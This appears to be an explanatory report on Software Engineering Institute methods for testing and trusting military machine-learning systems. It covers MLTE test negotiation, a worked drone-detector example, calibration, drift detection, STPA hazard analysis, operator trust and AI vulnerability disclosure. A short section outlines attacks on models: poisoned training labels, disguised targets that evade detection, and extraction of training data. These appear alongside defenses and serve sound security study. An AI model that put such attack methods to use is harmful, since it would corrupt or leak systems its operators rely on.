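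The developers then write a test case for each scenario. In MLTE's *model* code, a test case has a name, a stated goal, the identifiers of the scenarios it addresses, a measurement and a validator. The measurement is code that runs the model and returns a number. The validator compares that number with the passing condition, which comes from the scenario's response measure. A sample test case in the documentation requires an accuracy of at least 0.98.

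The identifiers let a reader trace a test back to the need behind it, and the software partly checks them. In MLTE's *test_suite* code, saving a test case fails with an error if none of the scenarios it cites is on a negotiation card. But the check does not detect scenarios without tests, so it would not catch a team that agreed on a memory limit and never measured memory.

### A drone detector, worked through

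Suppose an army unit wants a small drone to mark vehicles in its camera images, using only its onboard computer. At the first negotiation, the unit reports that a soldier watching live video found 80% of the vehicles in an exercise, and this becomes the baseline. An early model finds 88% in internal testing, so the project continues to a second negotiation, where the participants work out what the drone itself requires.

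Like the drone in the earlier example, this one flies at 5 meters a second and has to process ten images a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. The flight software and video take half of the onboard computer's 1,024 megabytes of memory, leaving 512. At dusk the camera's shutter has to stay open for a twenty-fifth of a second. The drone moves 20 centimeters in that time, so if each pixel covers 2 centimeters of ground, the image of every vehicle blurs by 10 pixels. The unit will accept only slightly worse results at dusk.

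| Quality | Accuracy | Response time | Memory use | Tolerance of blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | A sharp image | An image | An hour of continuous images | An image smeared over 10 pixels |
| Source | Drone camera | Drone camera | Drone camera | Drone camera |
| Environment | Daylight flight | Normal flight, onboard computer | Normal flight, with flight software running | Flight at dusk |
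| Response | Marks the vehicles | Returns its detections | Processes every image | Marks the vehicles |
| Response measure | Finds at least 90% | At most 100 milliseconds for 99% of images | Never more than 512 megabytes | Finds at most 5 percentage points fewer than in sharp images |

A real card would also limit false alarms, because a detector that marked every bush as a vehicle would meet the accuracy requirement. A model that was equally bad on sharp and blurred images would meet the blur requirement, so that requirement works only alongside the accuracy requirement.

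The developers write four test cases. They collect sharp images containing 2,000 vehicles that the model has not seen, and make a copy of each image with 10 pixels of artificial blur. They run the speed and memory tests on the drone's computer, because testing on an office workstation would repeat the kind of mismatch that the process is meant to prevent.

| Test case | Evidence | Passing condition | Result |
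|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,846 of 2,000 vehicles found (92.3%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Response time | 99% of images took 84 milliseconds or less | At most 100 milliseconds | Pass |
| Memory use | Peak of 431 megabytes | At most 512 megabytes | Pass |
| Tolerance of blur | 1,690 of 2,000 found (84.5%), 7.8 points fewer | At most 5 points fewer | **Fail** |

With 2,000 vehicles, the margin of error on accuracy is a little over one percentage point, so the true accuracy is very probably above 90% for images like these. The 7.8-point drop in blurred images is also too large to attribute to chance. A team that reported only accuracy would have delivered this model, and the unit would have discovered the problem in the field.

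After the failed test, everyone goes back to the card. The unit could fly at half speed at dusk, which would halve the blur but also the ground the drone covers in an hour. It could accept the 7.8-point loss and change the requirement. Or the developers could retrain the model with blurred images added. Suppose the retrained model finds 91.6% of vehicles in sharp images and 87.9% in blurred ones. The gap is now 3.7 points, so the model passes the blur test, though it is slightly less accurate on sharp images. The developers have to repeat the other tests too, because this is a different model. They should use fresh images if they can, since repeated adjustments against the same 2,000 vehicles would inflate the scores. And because they made the blur with software, they still need some real pictures taken at dusk, when images are also darker and grainier.

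### Why the timing of tests matters

Different organizations usually test a military system in turn. The contractor tests the model before delivery, government engineers test the system during development, and operational testers then try it in field conditions. Lewis describes these groups as segregated and disconnected. If operational testers find a fault caused by the model, the work goes back through the earlier stages and delays accumulate. With MLTE, the contractor would deliver test code and evidence along with the model, and government testers could rerun the tests, extend them and concentrate on what remained uncertain.

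In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) also recommends involving testers early. It warns that these systems change configuration so quickly that evaluators have trouble generalizing from any one test. This is a good argument for automated tests that can be rerun after every change.

Lewis proposed to judge the approach by how long a system takes to pass all its operational tests after development testing ends. This is a sensible measure, but the 2024 presentation gives no figures for it. It says that the Army's AI center used MLTE with "very positive feedback and results" but doesn't say what the results were. The developers have kept the software current, with new releases on PyPI, the public index of Python software, in December 2025 and February 2026.

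### Thirty qualities of a component

A team can negotiate only about qualities that someone thinks to raise. To help with this, software engineers have long used standard lists of qualities, called quality models. The best known is ISO 25010, from the International Organization for Standardization, and ISO 25059 adapts it to AI. In February 2026, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues objected in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* that the AI standard mixes properties of a whole system with properties of the model inside it. Their example is co-existence, a product's ability to share computers with other products without harming them. Model developers can't test co-existence on their own, but they can test how much memory the model uses, which affects it.

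The team copied 163 quality attributes word for word from three ISO standards and two published studies, one from the travel company Booking.com and one from academic researchers. Four members, two from software engineering and two from data science, wrote each attribute on a card and sorted the cards by meaning into 80 groups. They then marked whether each group could be tested by a developer on the component, belonged to the system but placed requirements on the component, or made sense only for the whole system. A group could have more than one mark. They judged 44 groups testable on the component. After writing definitions, merging overlaps and bringing in a fifth person, they had 30 attributes in seven categories.

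| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Behavior analysis | Analyzability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | Deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilization, robustness, time behavior |
| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
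| Responsible AI | Compliance, economic risk consideration, fairness, health and safety risk consideration, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk consideration |
| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance (protection against malicious use) |

Several definitions separate ideas that people often confuse. Repeatability means the same model gives equivalent answers to equivalent inputs, while reproducibility means training again on similar data gives an equivalent model. Reliability concerns normal operation. Robustness concerns how well the model keeps its accuracy under specified faults or conditions, so the drone's blur requirement is a robustness requirement. The drone's speed and memory limits come under time behavior and resource utilization, and accuracy is a form of functional correctness.

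The raters' agreement on the marks was moderate. Lewis and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.539. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would have produced agreement half the time, for example, 0.539 would correspond to agreement about 77% of the time. The team expected people of such different backgrounds to disagree and resolved their differences by discussion. That is a reasonable way to write a checklist, but it means another team might have drawn the line between component and system elsewhere.

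They all agreed to remove scalability, even though "scalable" is one of the institute's three pillars of AI engineering. They considered it mainly a property of the system and the computers that serve the model. The model contributes to scalability by running quickly and being easy to deploy, and both qualities are on the list.

They also left out data quality, which they plan to cover in a separate model. Until they do, the list has a large gap, because many of the misunderstandings in the mismatch study concerned data.

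### What practitioners test now

In August and September 2025 the researchers surveyed people they had invited from a government technology center, a software research institute and a large industrial organization, and received 22 complete responses. Just over half of the respondents either did not know about quality attributes or had only read about them.

Before rating the new list, respondents named the properties they tested, in their own words. The researchers grouped their 128 answers into 44 properties. Accuracy and closely related scores made up about 19% of the answers. Inference quality, latency (the delay before a model responds) and bias came next with about 6% each, and most of the other properties came up only once or twice. Lewis and colleagues see an "overwhelming dominance" of predictive quality, which they take as confirmation that most testing today focuses on it.

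The figures support a weaker conclusion. About 24 of the 128 answers concerned accuracy, or roughly one per respondent. People gave nearly six answers on average, so if everyone had named accuracy once, its share would have been only 17%. The 19% is therefore consistent with almost everyone testing accuracy, and it also shows that respondents could name many other things to test. We don't know how often they test those other things, because the question's wording, "do you (or should you) usually test," covers both what people do and what they think they should do. It would be better to ask each person which tests they ran on their last model.

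The respondents considered 70% of the 44 properties relevant to both traditional models and LLMs. Of the 30 attributes in the quality model, they rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness the most important. They rated explainability, domain adaptability, portability, replaceability and reusability the least important. The researchers suspect that maintenance scored low because most teams are still building their first systems and have not yet had to maintain them.

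Resistance to malicious use ranked as the hardest attribute to test, followed by resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. Resource utilization and time behavior were among the easiest. A team that wants to test more than accuracy could therefore easily start with memory and speed, as in the drone example. But it might stop there and produce a longer report that still has no information about how the model behaves under attack.

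All 22 respondents agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes in testing leads to earlier detection of more kinds of problems. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they had accepted an invitation to a survey about quality attributes, they answered this question after reading the full list, and nobody checked their opinion against actual defects. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and plan a larger evaluation and a study of people using the list within MLTE. Finding out whether the list prevents failures would require comparing the faults that appear after delivery in similar projects with and without it, which the 2026 paper doesn't attempt.

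### When nobody can state the requirement

The method assumes that participants can say what they need before the model is in use. Often they can. A drone's memory is listed on its data sheet, and its speed and camera determine how quickly the model has to respond. An acceptable rate of false alarms is much harder to choose for soldiers who have never worked with the system. They may ask for a limit of one an hour, then find in the field that even this makes them ignore the screen.

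MLTE deals with this by letting a team renegotiate at any time. That is realistic, but a team can then easily lower a requirement until the model passes. In the drone example, the unit might have had a good reason to accept a loss of 7.8 points at dusk, or it might have accepted the loss only to meet a deadline. To tell the difference, a buyer should keep the earlier versions of the card and ask for the reason behind each change.

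Some requirements are difficult to test even after people agree on them, because nobody knows the right answers. Respondents to the 2025 survey named this as a common problem, especially with LLMs. One said the best evidence often comes from what a user does after seeing a prediction, which systems do not always record. Another noted that teams using an LLM usually don't know what data it was trained on, so they can't rule out that the test questions were in the data.

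The environment part of a scenario is especially difficult in military work. One respondent described an operational environment that was "very, very fluid and disjoint," and another worried about failures that nobody has thought of yet. The drone team could write a scenario for blur because it could calculate the blur from the shutter time. But an opponent who wants to hide a truck will look for a condition missing from the card, such as smoke or an unusual paint pattern, and the unit cannot tell from passing test results how the detector would perform there.

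## Knowing when a deployed system can be relied on

Even when a detector has passed every test on its negotiation card, soldiers and analysts in the field have no labeled images to check its answers against, so they have to decide on other grounds whether to believe it. The SEI's work on this problem covers a model's confidence estimates, changes in the data it receives, hazards that arise outside the model, and operators' trust in the results.

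### Confidence scores and calibration

Most classifiers output a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. For example, if it always gives 0.6 confidence and is right 60% of the time, a commander can plan around it. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 0.99 confidence is more accurate but poorly calibrated, because its error rate is 10% rather than the 1% its confidence implies.

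The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts the predictions into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (group size / total predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier that sorts vehicles into trucks and cars makes 1,000 predictions, at only two levels of confidence.

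| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 0.78 | | **ECE = 0.07** |

The model's confidence is too high in both groups, by an average of seven percentage points, which is an ECE of 0.07. A buyer could use ECE to turn practice 8, on designing for ambiguous output, into a contract requirement. If the contract allowed an ECE of at most 0.05 on images from the place of use, this classifier would fail.

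A developer could meet such a limit by making the classifier report a confidence of 0.78 for every image. Because the classifier is right 78% of the time overall, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would no longer help an operator tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises against building policy around specific metrics partly for this reason. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

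The average can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose half of the 400 predictions at 0.70 come from daylight images and half from dusk images. If 70% of the daylight answers and 50% of the dusk answers are right, the group still averages 60% and the ECE is still 0.07. But the model's confidence is exactly right in daylight and 20 percentage points too high at dusk. Testers therefore need to calculate the error separately for each condition that matters to the mission.

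Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. A classifier first gives each possible answer a raw score, which can be any number, and a standard formula turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1. With two possible answers, the confidence depends only on *d*, the difference between their scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95, and a difference of 0.85 gives 0.70. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same constant, which engineers choose using labeled images kept out of training. In the example, dividing by 1.36 lowers 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.65, which cuts the ECE from 0.07 to 0.02. The model's answers don't change, so it is no more accurate, but its confidence is closer to its actual accuracy.

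### Inputs unlike the training data

The correction is only reliable for images like those the engineers used to choose the constant. *Out of Distribution Detection*, by SEI researchers Heim and Frank, gives two hypothetical examples of failures on unfamiliar inputs. In one, a surveillance system that learned to identify certain vehicles in the desert is moved to snowy mountains, where it starts to mistake civilian vehicles for military targets. In the other, a diagnosis system for battlefield injuries encounters a new kind of wound and confidently recommends a standard treatment that is wrong. Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify inputs that are too unlike the training data for the model's answers to be reliable.

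A model can be highly confident about an object it was never trained to recognize, partly because its confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose a clear photograph of a truck gets a raw score of 6 for "truck" and 3 for "car," while a snow-covered tent, which resembles neither, gets −4 and −7. The difference is 3 in both cases, so the model labels both objects "truck" with 0.95 confidence. Because the model has no option for "neither," its confidence in the second case means only that the tent looks more like a truck than a car.

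Engineers can look for such inputs in several ways. They can check whether all the raw scores are unusually low, which would catch the tent. They can also compare the new image with the training images. The model converts each image into a long list of numbers that summarizes its appearance, and a detector can measure how far the new image's list is from the nearest training images' lists. Engineers can also run several separately trained models and see whether they disagree, although the small drone described earlier had too little computing power to run five versions at full speed.

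Each method needs a cutoff. Suppose the drone team chooses one that flags only 1% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, the drone processes 36,000 an hour, so it would flag about 360 ordinary images every hour, and soldiers would soon ignore the warnings. The team could alert the soldier only after ten flagged images in a row, which would remove many isolated false alarms but delay warnings by one second. A cutoff that flags fewer images would also help, but it would miss more strange ones. The team can measure how often this happens only for the kinds of strange image it has thought to collect, so a detector that catches every tent in testing may still miss a burned-out bus.

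A warning also has to lead to some action. According to the Department of Defense, a trustworthy system can, among other things, report problems it cannot handle and let people take control when something goes wrong. If a person only monitors the system and steps in when necessary, the department's guidebook recommends testing whether the system detects the anomaly and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively.

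### Drift and the Portend tool

Checking images one at a time will not reveal every problem, because the mix of images can change even if each one looks familiar, as when missile launchers become rarer. DataEval's *Drift*, part of the documentation for a software library, defines drift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers between training and deployment. If X is the image and Y is the correct label, this distribution has two parts:

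P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

The first part, P(X), is how often each kind of image occurs. Haze changes it by making hazy images more common. The second part, P(Y | X), is how likely each label is to be correct for a given image. If a militia starts moving fighters in farm trucks, the correct label for a picture of a farm truck may change from "civilian" to "military," even though the picture looks the same.

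Hansen, Echeverría and colleagues at the SEI introduced Portend, an open-source set of tools that simulates drift and identifies suitable metrics for detecting it once a model is in use. In the field, a team will usually have these metrics but no labeled images. It therefore makes sense to do this work before deployment, when the team can still use labeled images to see how much a change harms the model and which metrics reveal the harm.

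The drone detector can illustrate the procedure, with invented numbers. The team expects haze, so it adds artificial haze to its test images at three strengths and runs the retrained detector on each set. It also records the detector's average confidence and the images' average distance from the training images, on a scale where clear images average 1. The drone could calculate both in flight without knowing the right answers.

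| Artificial haze | Vehicles found | Average confidence | Average distance from training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Light | 90.4% | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| Moderate | 86.1% | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| Heavy | 73.8% | 0.91 | 3.2 |

Confidence hardly changes even when the detector misses a quarter of the vehicles, so it would make a poor alarm. Distance rises steadily, so the team chooses it and then has to set the alarm level. If distance varies between 0.8 and 1.4 on ordinary clear days, an alarm at 1.3 would keep going off for no reason, while an alarm at 3 would not go off until the detector was already doing badly. An alarm at 1.7 is above the ordinary variation, but by then the detector would be finding about 88% of vehicles, slightly below the unit's 90% requirement. The unit would have to accept that delay to avoid constant false alarms.

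This approach prepares a team only for the changes it simulates. Artificial haze, like the blur in the earlier test, may not match real conditions. The Department of Defense recommends a related technique, automatic domain randomization, in which software generates many test scenarios by varying things like lighting, weather and sensor noise. It warns that choosing realistic ranges takes expert knowledge of the field. An alarm based on averages may also miss an opponent who disguises only a few vehicles.

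The farm trucks are a harder problem because the correct labels have changed but the images have not, so the team can't detect the change by measuring the images alone. It would need people to check a sample of recent detections against other information, such as reports from the ground. That is slow and expensive, and it may be impossible in a war zone.

Even a good drift alarm is of little use if nobody can retest or retrain the model. The guidebook says traditional acquisition assumes that a system stays the same after deployment and needs no more testing. A program budgeted on that assumption could have a working alarm but no money to respond to it.

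### How an accurate model can still be unsafe

Calibration and drift both concern the model and its data. Accidents can also come from the way that sound parts work together, and the SEI uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for them. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out this method of hazard analysis in a 2018 handbook. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, lists four steps:

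1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Model the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part and what information comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning actions that would create a hazard in some situation. Failing to act or acting too late can also be unsafe.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

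*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) applies the method to a system that answers questions about military planning orders. A single order can run to more than 100 pages, so a tool that finds the relevant passage could save a planning staff a lot of time. The system's embedding model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. A retrieval agent uses the vector to find relevant records, and an LLM writes an answer from them.

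The loss to prevent is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard that could lead to it is a wrong answer. Schulker, a data scientist in the SEI's CERT Division, found 17 unsafe control actions in the system.

| Part of the system | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | Gives a wrong vector, gives it too late, or gives none |
| Retrieval agent | Misses relevant records, returns irrelevant ones, returns them too late, or returns none |
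| LLM | Gives an untrue answer, answers too late, does not answer, or reveals information it should not share |
| Remote interface | Does not pass on inputs, or does not pass on outputs |
| System as a whole | Gives access to unauthorized people, responds too late, or gives answers that are hard to use |
| Human user | Does not oversee the outputs |

A test of whether the LLM answers factually would directly address only one of the 17. It would miss, for example, the retrieval agent's failure to return relevant records that exist. Suppose Monday's order lists a bridge as open, and an amendment on Tuesday morning closes it. The database adds new documents every night, as its designers intended. At noon on Tuesday, a planner asks about the bridge. The retrieval agent finds the best match in the database, which is Monday's order, and the LLM accurately reports the order's statement that the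 bridge is open. The planner sends a convoy to a closed bridge, although no component has malfunctioned.

The next step is to write a constraint that would prevent this. Schulker's examples of constraints include data curation and automated testing. For the bridge, the designers could require that every amendment be searchable within five minutes of its release. They could also require the system to show when it last updated its records and to refuse to answer if the update is too old. Both requirements address outdated records, a problem that training a better LLM would not have solved. A tester can check the first requirement by releasing a dummy amendment, waiting five minutes and asking about it. In MLTE, a team could write that requirement as a scenario on the negotiation card, with five minutes as the response measure.

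Schulker also compared the unsafe actions with existing ways of measuring LLMs. Some classes of metrics were unrelated to the losses the system had to prevent, and in January 2024 he found that the research literature on LLMs did not help measure cybersecurity and information security risks. With STPA, a team can therefore drop tests that don't matter to its mission and see which ones are missing.

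The Department of Defense recommends STPA for autonomous systems too, partly because it can reveal confusion about when control passes between a person and a machine. But the department warns in its guidebook that the quality of the results may vary widely with the skill of the people involved. STPA also does not directly estimate how likely or severe a loss would be. It could show the planning staff that an out-of-date answer is possible, but they would need tests or operating records to find out how often one occurs.

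Research outside the institute suggests that the method can handle different kinds of AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it in three case studies involving linear regression (a simple statistical method), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative models. Like Schulker's work, these case studies demonstrate the analysis but do not show that it prevents accidents. The Software Engineering Institute was still presenting the method for AI systems in a webcast in April 2026.

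### Trust that matches the system

One item on Schulker's list is a person who does not oversee the outputs, which is more likely when people trust a system too much. In her slides on human-centered AI, Carol Smith defines over-trust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and says it may lead to misuse. Distrust, the opposite, may lead people to stop using a system that would have helped them. Calibrated trust lies between the two. It draws on personal experience, the current situation and evidence about the system, so it changes over time and differs from person to person.

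In a hypothetical test that could measure it, three operators each see the same 200 alarms from a detector, 160 of them correct and 40 false.

| Operator | Right alarms accepted | Wrong alarms accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 160 | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| B | 90 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 74 |
| C | 150 of 160 | 8 of 40 | 18 |

Operator A accepts everything and over-trusts the detector. Operator B is so suspicious that she rejects 70 good alarms and makes the most mistakes. Operator C's trust is the best calibrated, because he relies on the detector mainly when it is right. A questionnaire about trust alone would probably rank A first, C second and B last, but the ranking would not show who was using the detector well. To judge that, testers also need to know how the detector performed on the same occasions.

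Operator C also needs some way to tell good alarms from bad ones, such as a reliable confidence score or a warning that the image is unusual. Smith expects people to develop calibrated trust if designers make a system's limits clear. For human-machine teaming, in which people and machines depend on each other to do a job, she also recommends making a safe state easy to reach and an unsafe one hard to reach. She says significant decisions should come with an explanation, and people should be able to override, appeal and reverse them. Designers should also state which responsibilities belong to people and which to the system. She offers these as design principles, not as results of trials.

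Some safeguards are hard to apply when time is short. The Department of Defense gives missile defense as an example. Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't guarantee human judgment, because the operator may not have time to respond effectively to an incoming missile, and may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. An on-screen explanation would help little in those few seconds, so the operator needs to learn the system's limits in training.

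### The trust center and its guidebook

In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon's office for research and engineering set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed at the time for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The center was to develop ways to measure that trust and to show that a system is safe and reliable before soldiers depend on it. Kimberly Sablon, responsible for trusted AI and autonomy at the Pentagon office, said the center would run experiments that combined live and simulated settings and kept people in the loop.

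On April 11, 2025, the center published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice on lethal autonomous weapons systems that use machine learning. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) describes the guidebook as guidance on developing and testing such weapons, emphasizing "system trustworthiness and operator trust." It draws on emerging practices, metrics and tools, according to *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026), and has companion guides, including a design framework for human-machine teaming.

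Developers and testers therefore have to measure both a system's trustworthiness and people's trust in it. The Department of Defense, which published its guidebook for autonomous systems five months later, treats trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure fairly objectively. A person's trust in the system varies with their experience, training and personality. *Letting Go of the Numbers* (2024), an SEI talk, adds that designers build a trustworthy system for a specific context of use, so a drone's good record in the desert doesn't show that it can be relied on in the mountains.

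The department's guidebook sets out what to measure in some detail.

| Subject | What testers should find out |
|---|---|
| System performance | When the system is effective, when it is unsafe or unreliable, and when its performance is uncertain |
| Situational awareness | How well people and machines perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next |
| Roles | Who has authority and responsibility, and how control passes between person and machine |
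| Communication | Whether the necessary information arrives in time and makes the system's intentions clear |
| Operator's condition | Whether the team's performance holds up under stress, fatigue and a heavy workload |
| Joint performance | Accuracy, response time and how closely the results follow the commander's intent |

The right test also depends on how much the person does. If a person must approve each action, testers should focus on whether the display supports an informed decision. If the system acts with no human oversight, they have to verify that it stays within its orders and makes accurate decisions. One system may switch between these modes during a mission, so testers also have to check the transitions, including what happens when the system relies on a person to intervene and nobody does.

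The department acknowledges that its measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature." It says that validating metrics for trust and situational awareness would take significant investment, and that people under stress may not behave as the tests assume.

The two guidebooks also leave out a large part of the SEI's subject. The center's guidebook is about lethal weapons, and the department's excludes decision aids that do not physically act. An intelligence analyst who uses software to find trucks in satellite images has the same problem of calibrated trust as a drone operator, but that software is outside the stated scope of both guidebooks.

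### Trials with soldiers

The center's work has included research with the people who would use weapons such as armed drones and four-legged robots with guns. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* how an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey collected data for the center from 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
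|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four kinds of drone, handled them and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used simulated versions of an armed drone and robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained and fought mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
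| Engineering event | 23 | Used robots and AI planning tools in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or fired a robot's gun |

The researchers wanted a new questionnaire because the existing ones came mostly from studies of civilians or of young military personnel with little field experience. Theirs asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding attacks on their own side. The researchers also put body cameras and audio recorders on soldiers and followed units for a month, from before their training until after the exercises.

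Mezzacappa and colleagues then checked the questionnaire with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures trust, the groups should correspond to recognizable parts of trust. Three of the four groups made some sense: whether the device works and follows the plan, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that ran opposite to what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The sample was also small, with only 67 participants across the three events used for this analysis.

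The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. The researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups, which had different levels of success with the drone. Well-calibrated trust should have been highest in the group whose drone worked best. Equipment failures made this difficult to test. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, so only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could finish a round of practice.

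The 2025 paper does not report how much the soldiers in each group trusted the drone, or whether their trust changed with its performance. Its main finding from operators is that the questionnaire needs improvement. The researchers were still processing the recordings and other data, and said future funding for the center would pay for a full analysis.

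## Finding, reporting and fixing security flaws

Haze, a new camera or a late database update can make an AI system fail by accident. An opponent can cause similar failures on purpose, and will look for new ones once defenders have fixed those they know about. The SEI has worked on the same problem in ordinary software since 1988. For AI security, part of its robust and secure pillar, the institute has mostly extended its existing software methods.

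### Learning, doing or revealing the wrong thing

SEI staff sort attacks on machine learning by whether they force a system to learn, do or reveal "the wrong thing," a phrase repeated in OODA Loop's *the challenges of and defending against adversarial machine learning*. An attacker can do this by manipulating the model, its data or both, and could make the truck detector fail in all three ways.

| Result | Example | Possible defense |
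|---|---|---|
| Learns the wrong thing | Someone slips mislabeled photographs into the training set, and the finished model overlooks one kind of truck | Record where every photograph came from and check a sample of the labels |
| Does the wrong thing | The truck's crew changes its appearance so that a sound model misses it | Compare the result with a second sensor, such as radar |
| Reveals the wrong thing | Someone who can query the model works out details of the secret photographs behind it | Limit who may use the model and how often |

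A team needs to consider each row separately, because a defense for one may not help with the others. For example, carefully checking the training photographs doesn't guarantee that a model will spot a disguised truck, and even a model that finds every truck can leak secrets.

Attackers can also target the software and hardware around the model instead of the model itself. For example, memory leaks in code that runs on graphics processors can expose sensitive information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

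Reuse makes all of this worse because many companies build products on the same few large models, so a flaw in one model can turn up in dozens of products from unrelated companies. Different developers can also make the same mistake independently. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by SEI and Carnegie Mellon researchers, describes how outside researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. The SEI's older security work provides the kind of coordination that might have prevented this.

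### The older system for software flaws

The CERT Coordination Center, part of the SEI's CERT Division, was the world's first computer security incident response team, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. Much of its work is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a person who finds a flaw reports it privately. The center checks the report, then identifies and warns the vendors whose products have the flaw, so they have some time to write a fix before the details become public.

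The arrangement is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and reporting it privately to one vendor. Immediate publication would let attackers use the flaw while every customer was still exposed. But a vendor told privately might ignore the problem, and other vendors with the same flaw would not learn of it. To keep vendors from delaying indefinitely, the center typically publishes the flaw 45 days after first trying to contact a vendor that does not answer or will not fix it.

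The center handles these exchanges on a web platform called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. The center can also give a flaw an identifier from a shared public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that vendors and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. A companion list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers general types of mistake, such as failing to check what a user types in. One CWE type may have thousands of CVE entries under it.

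The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. A few now have them. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, researchers used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 entries (about 1.57%) concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and only about 670 involved attacks on machine learning itself.

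This doesn't show that attacks on models are rare, since an entry exists only if somebody reported the flaw and somebody else accepted it as a vulnerability. Lauren McIlvenny, the SEI's technical director of threat analysis, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported.

### The AI response team

McIlvenny leads the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which the SEI launched in August 2023 and had fully running by October. Its four parts are an incident response group, tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks new threats. The team includes system administrators, network engineers, machine-learning practitioners and threat researchers, and university specialists join as needed. The team lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people a flaw affects.

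AISIRT focuses on systems that defense and national security organizations use. Its definition of a vulnerability covers ordinary software flaws, weaknesses in machine learning, and flaws that let an attack combine the two. After about six months, McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, the director of the CERT Division, told a security conference that they had learned that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that these occur throughout a system, not only in its model. They also found that the complexity of AI systems made problems harder to diagnose, and that adequate tools for finding flaws did not yet exist. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

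The lessons are plausible, but Infosecurity Magazine gives no case counts to support them. Carnegie Mellon's announcements about the team also don't say how many reports it has received or what share led to a fix. Outsiders therefore have to judge the process from the cases that the CERT Coordination Center publishes.

### From a report to a public notice

A person who finds an AI flaw can report it to AISIRT through the web form that the center uses for software flaws. Staff then decide whether the problem is real and who else might have it. If the case warrants it, they contact the developers, the vendors and any companies that have built the model into their own products, and then publish a notice.

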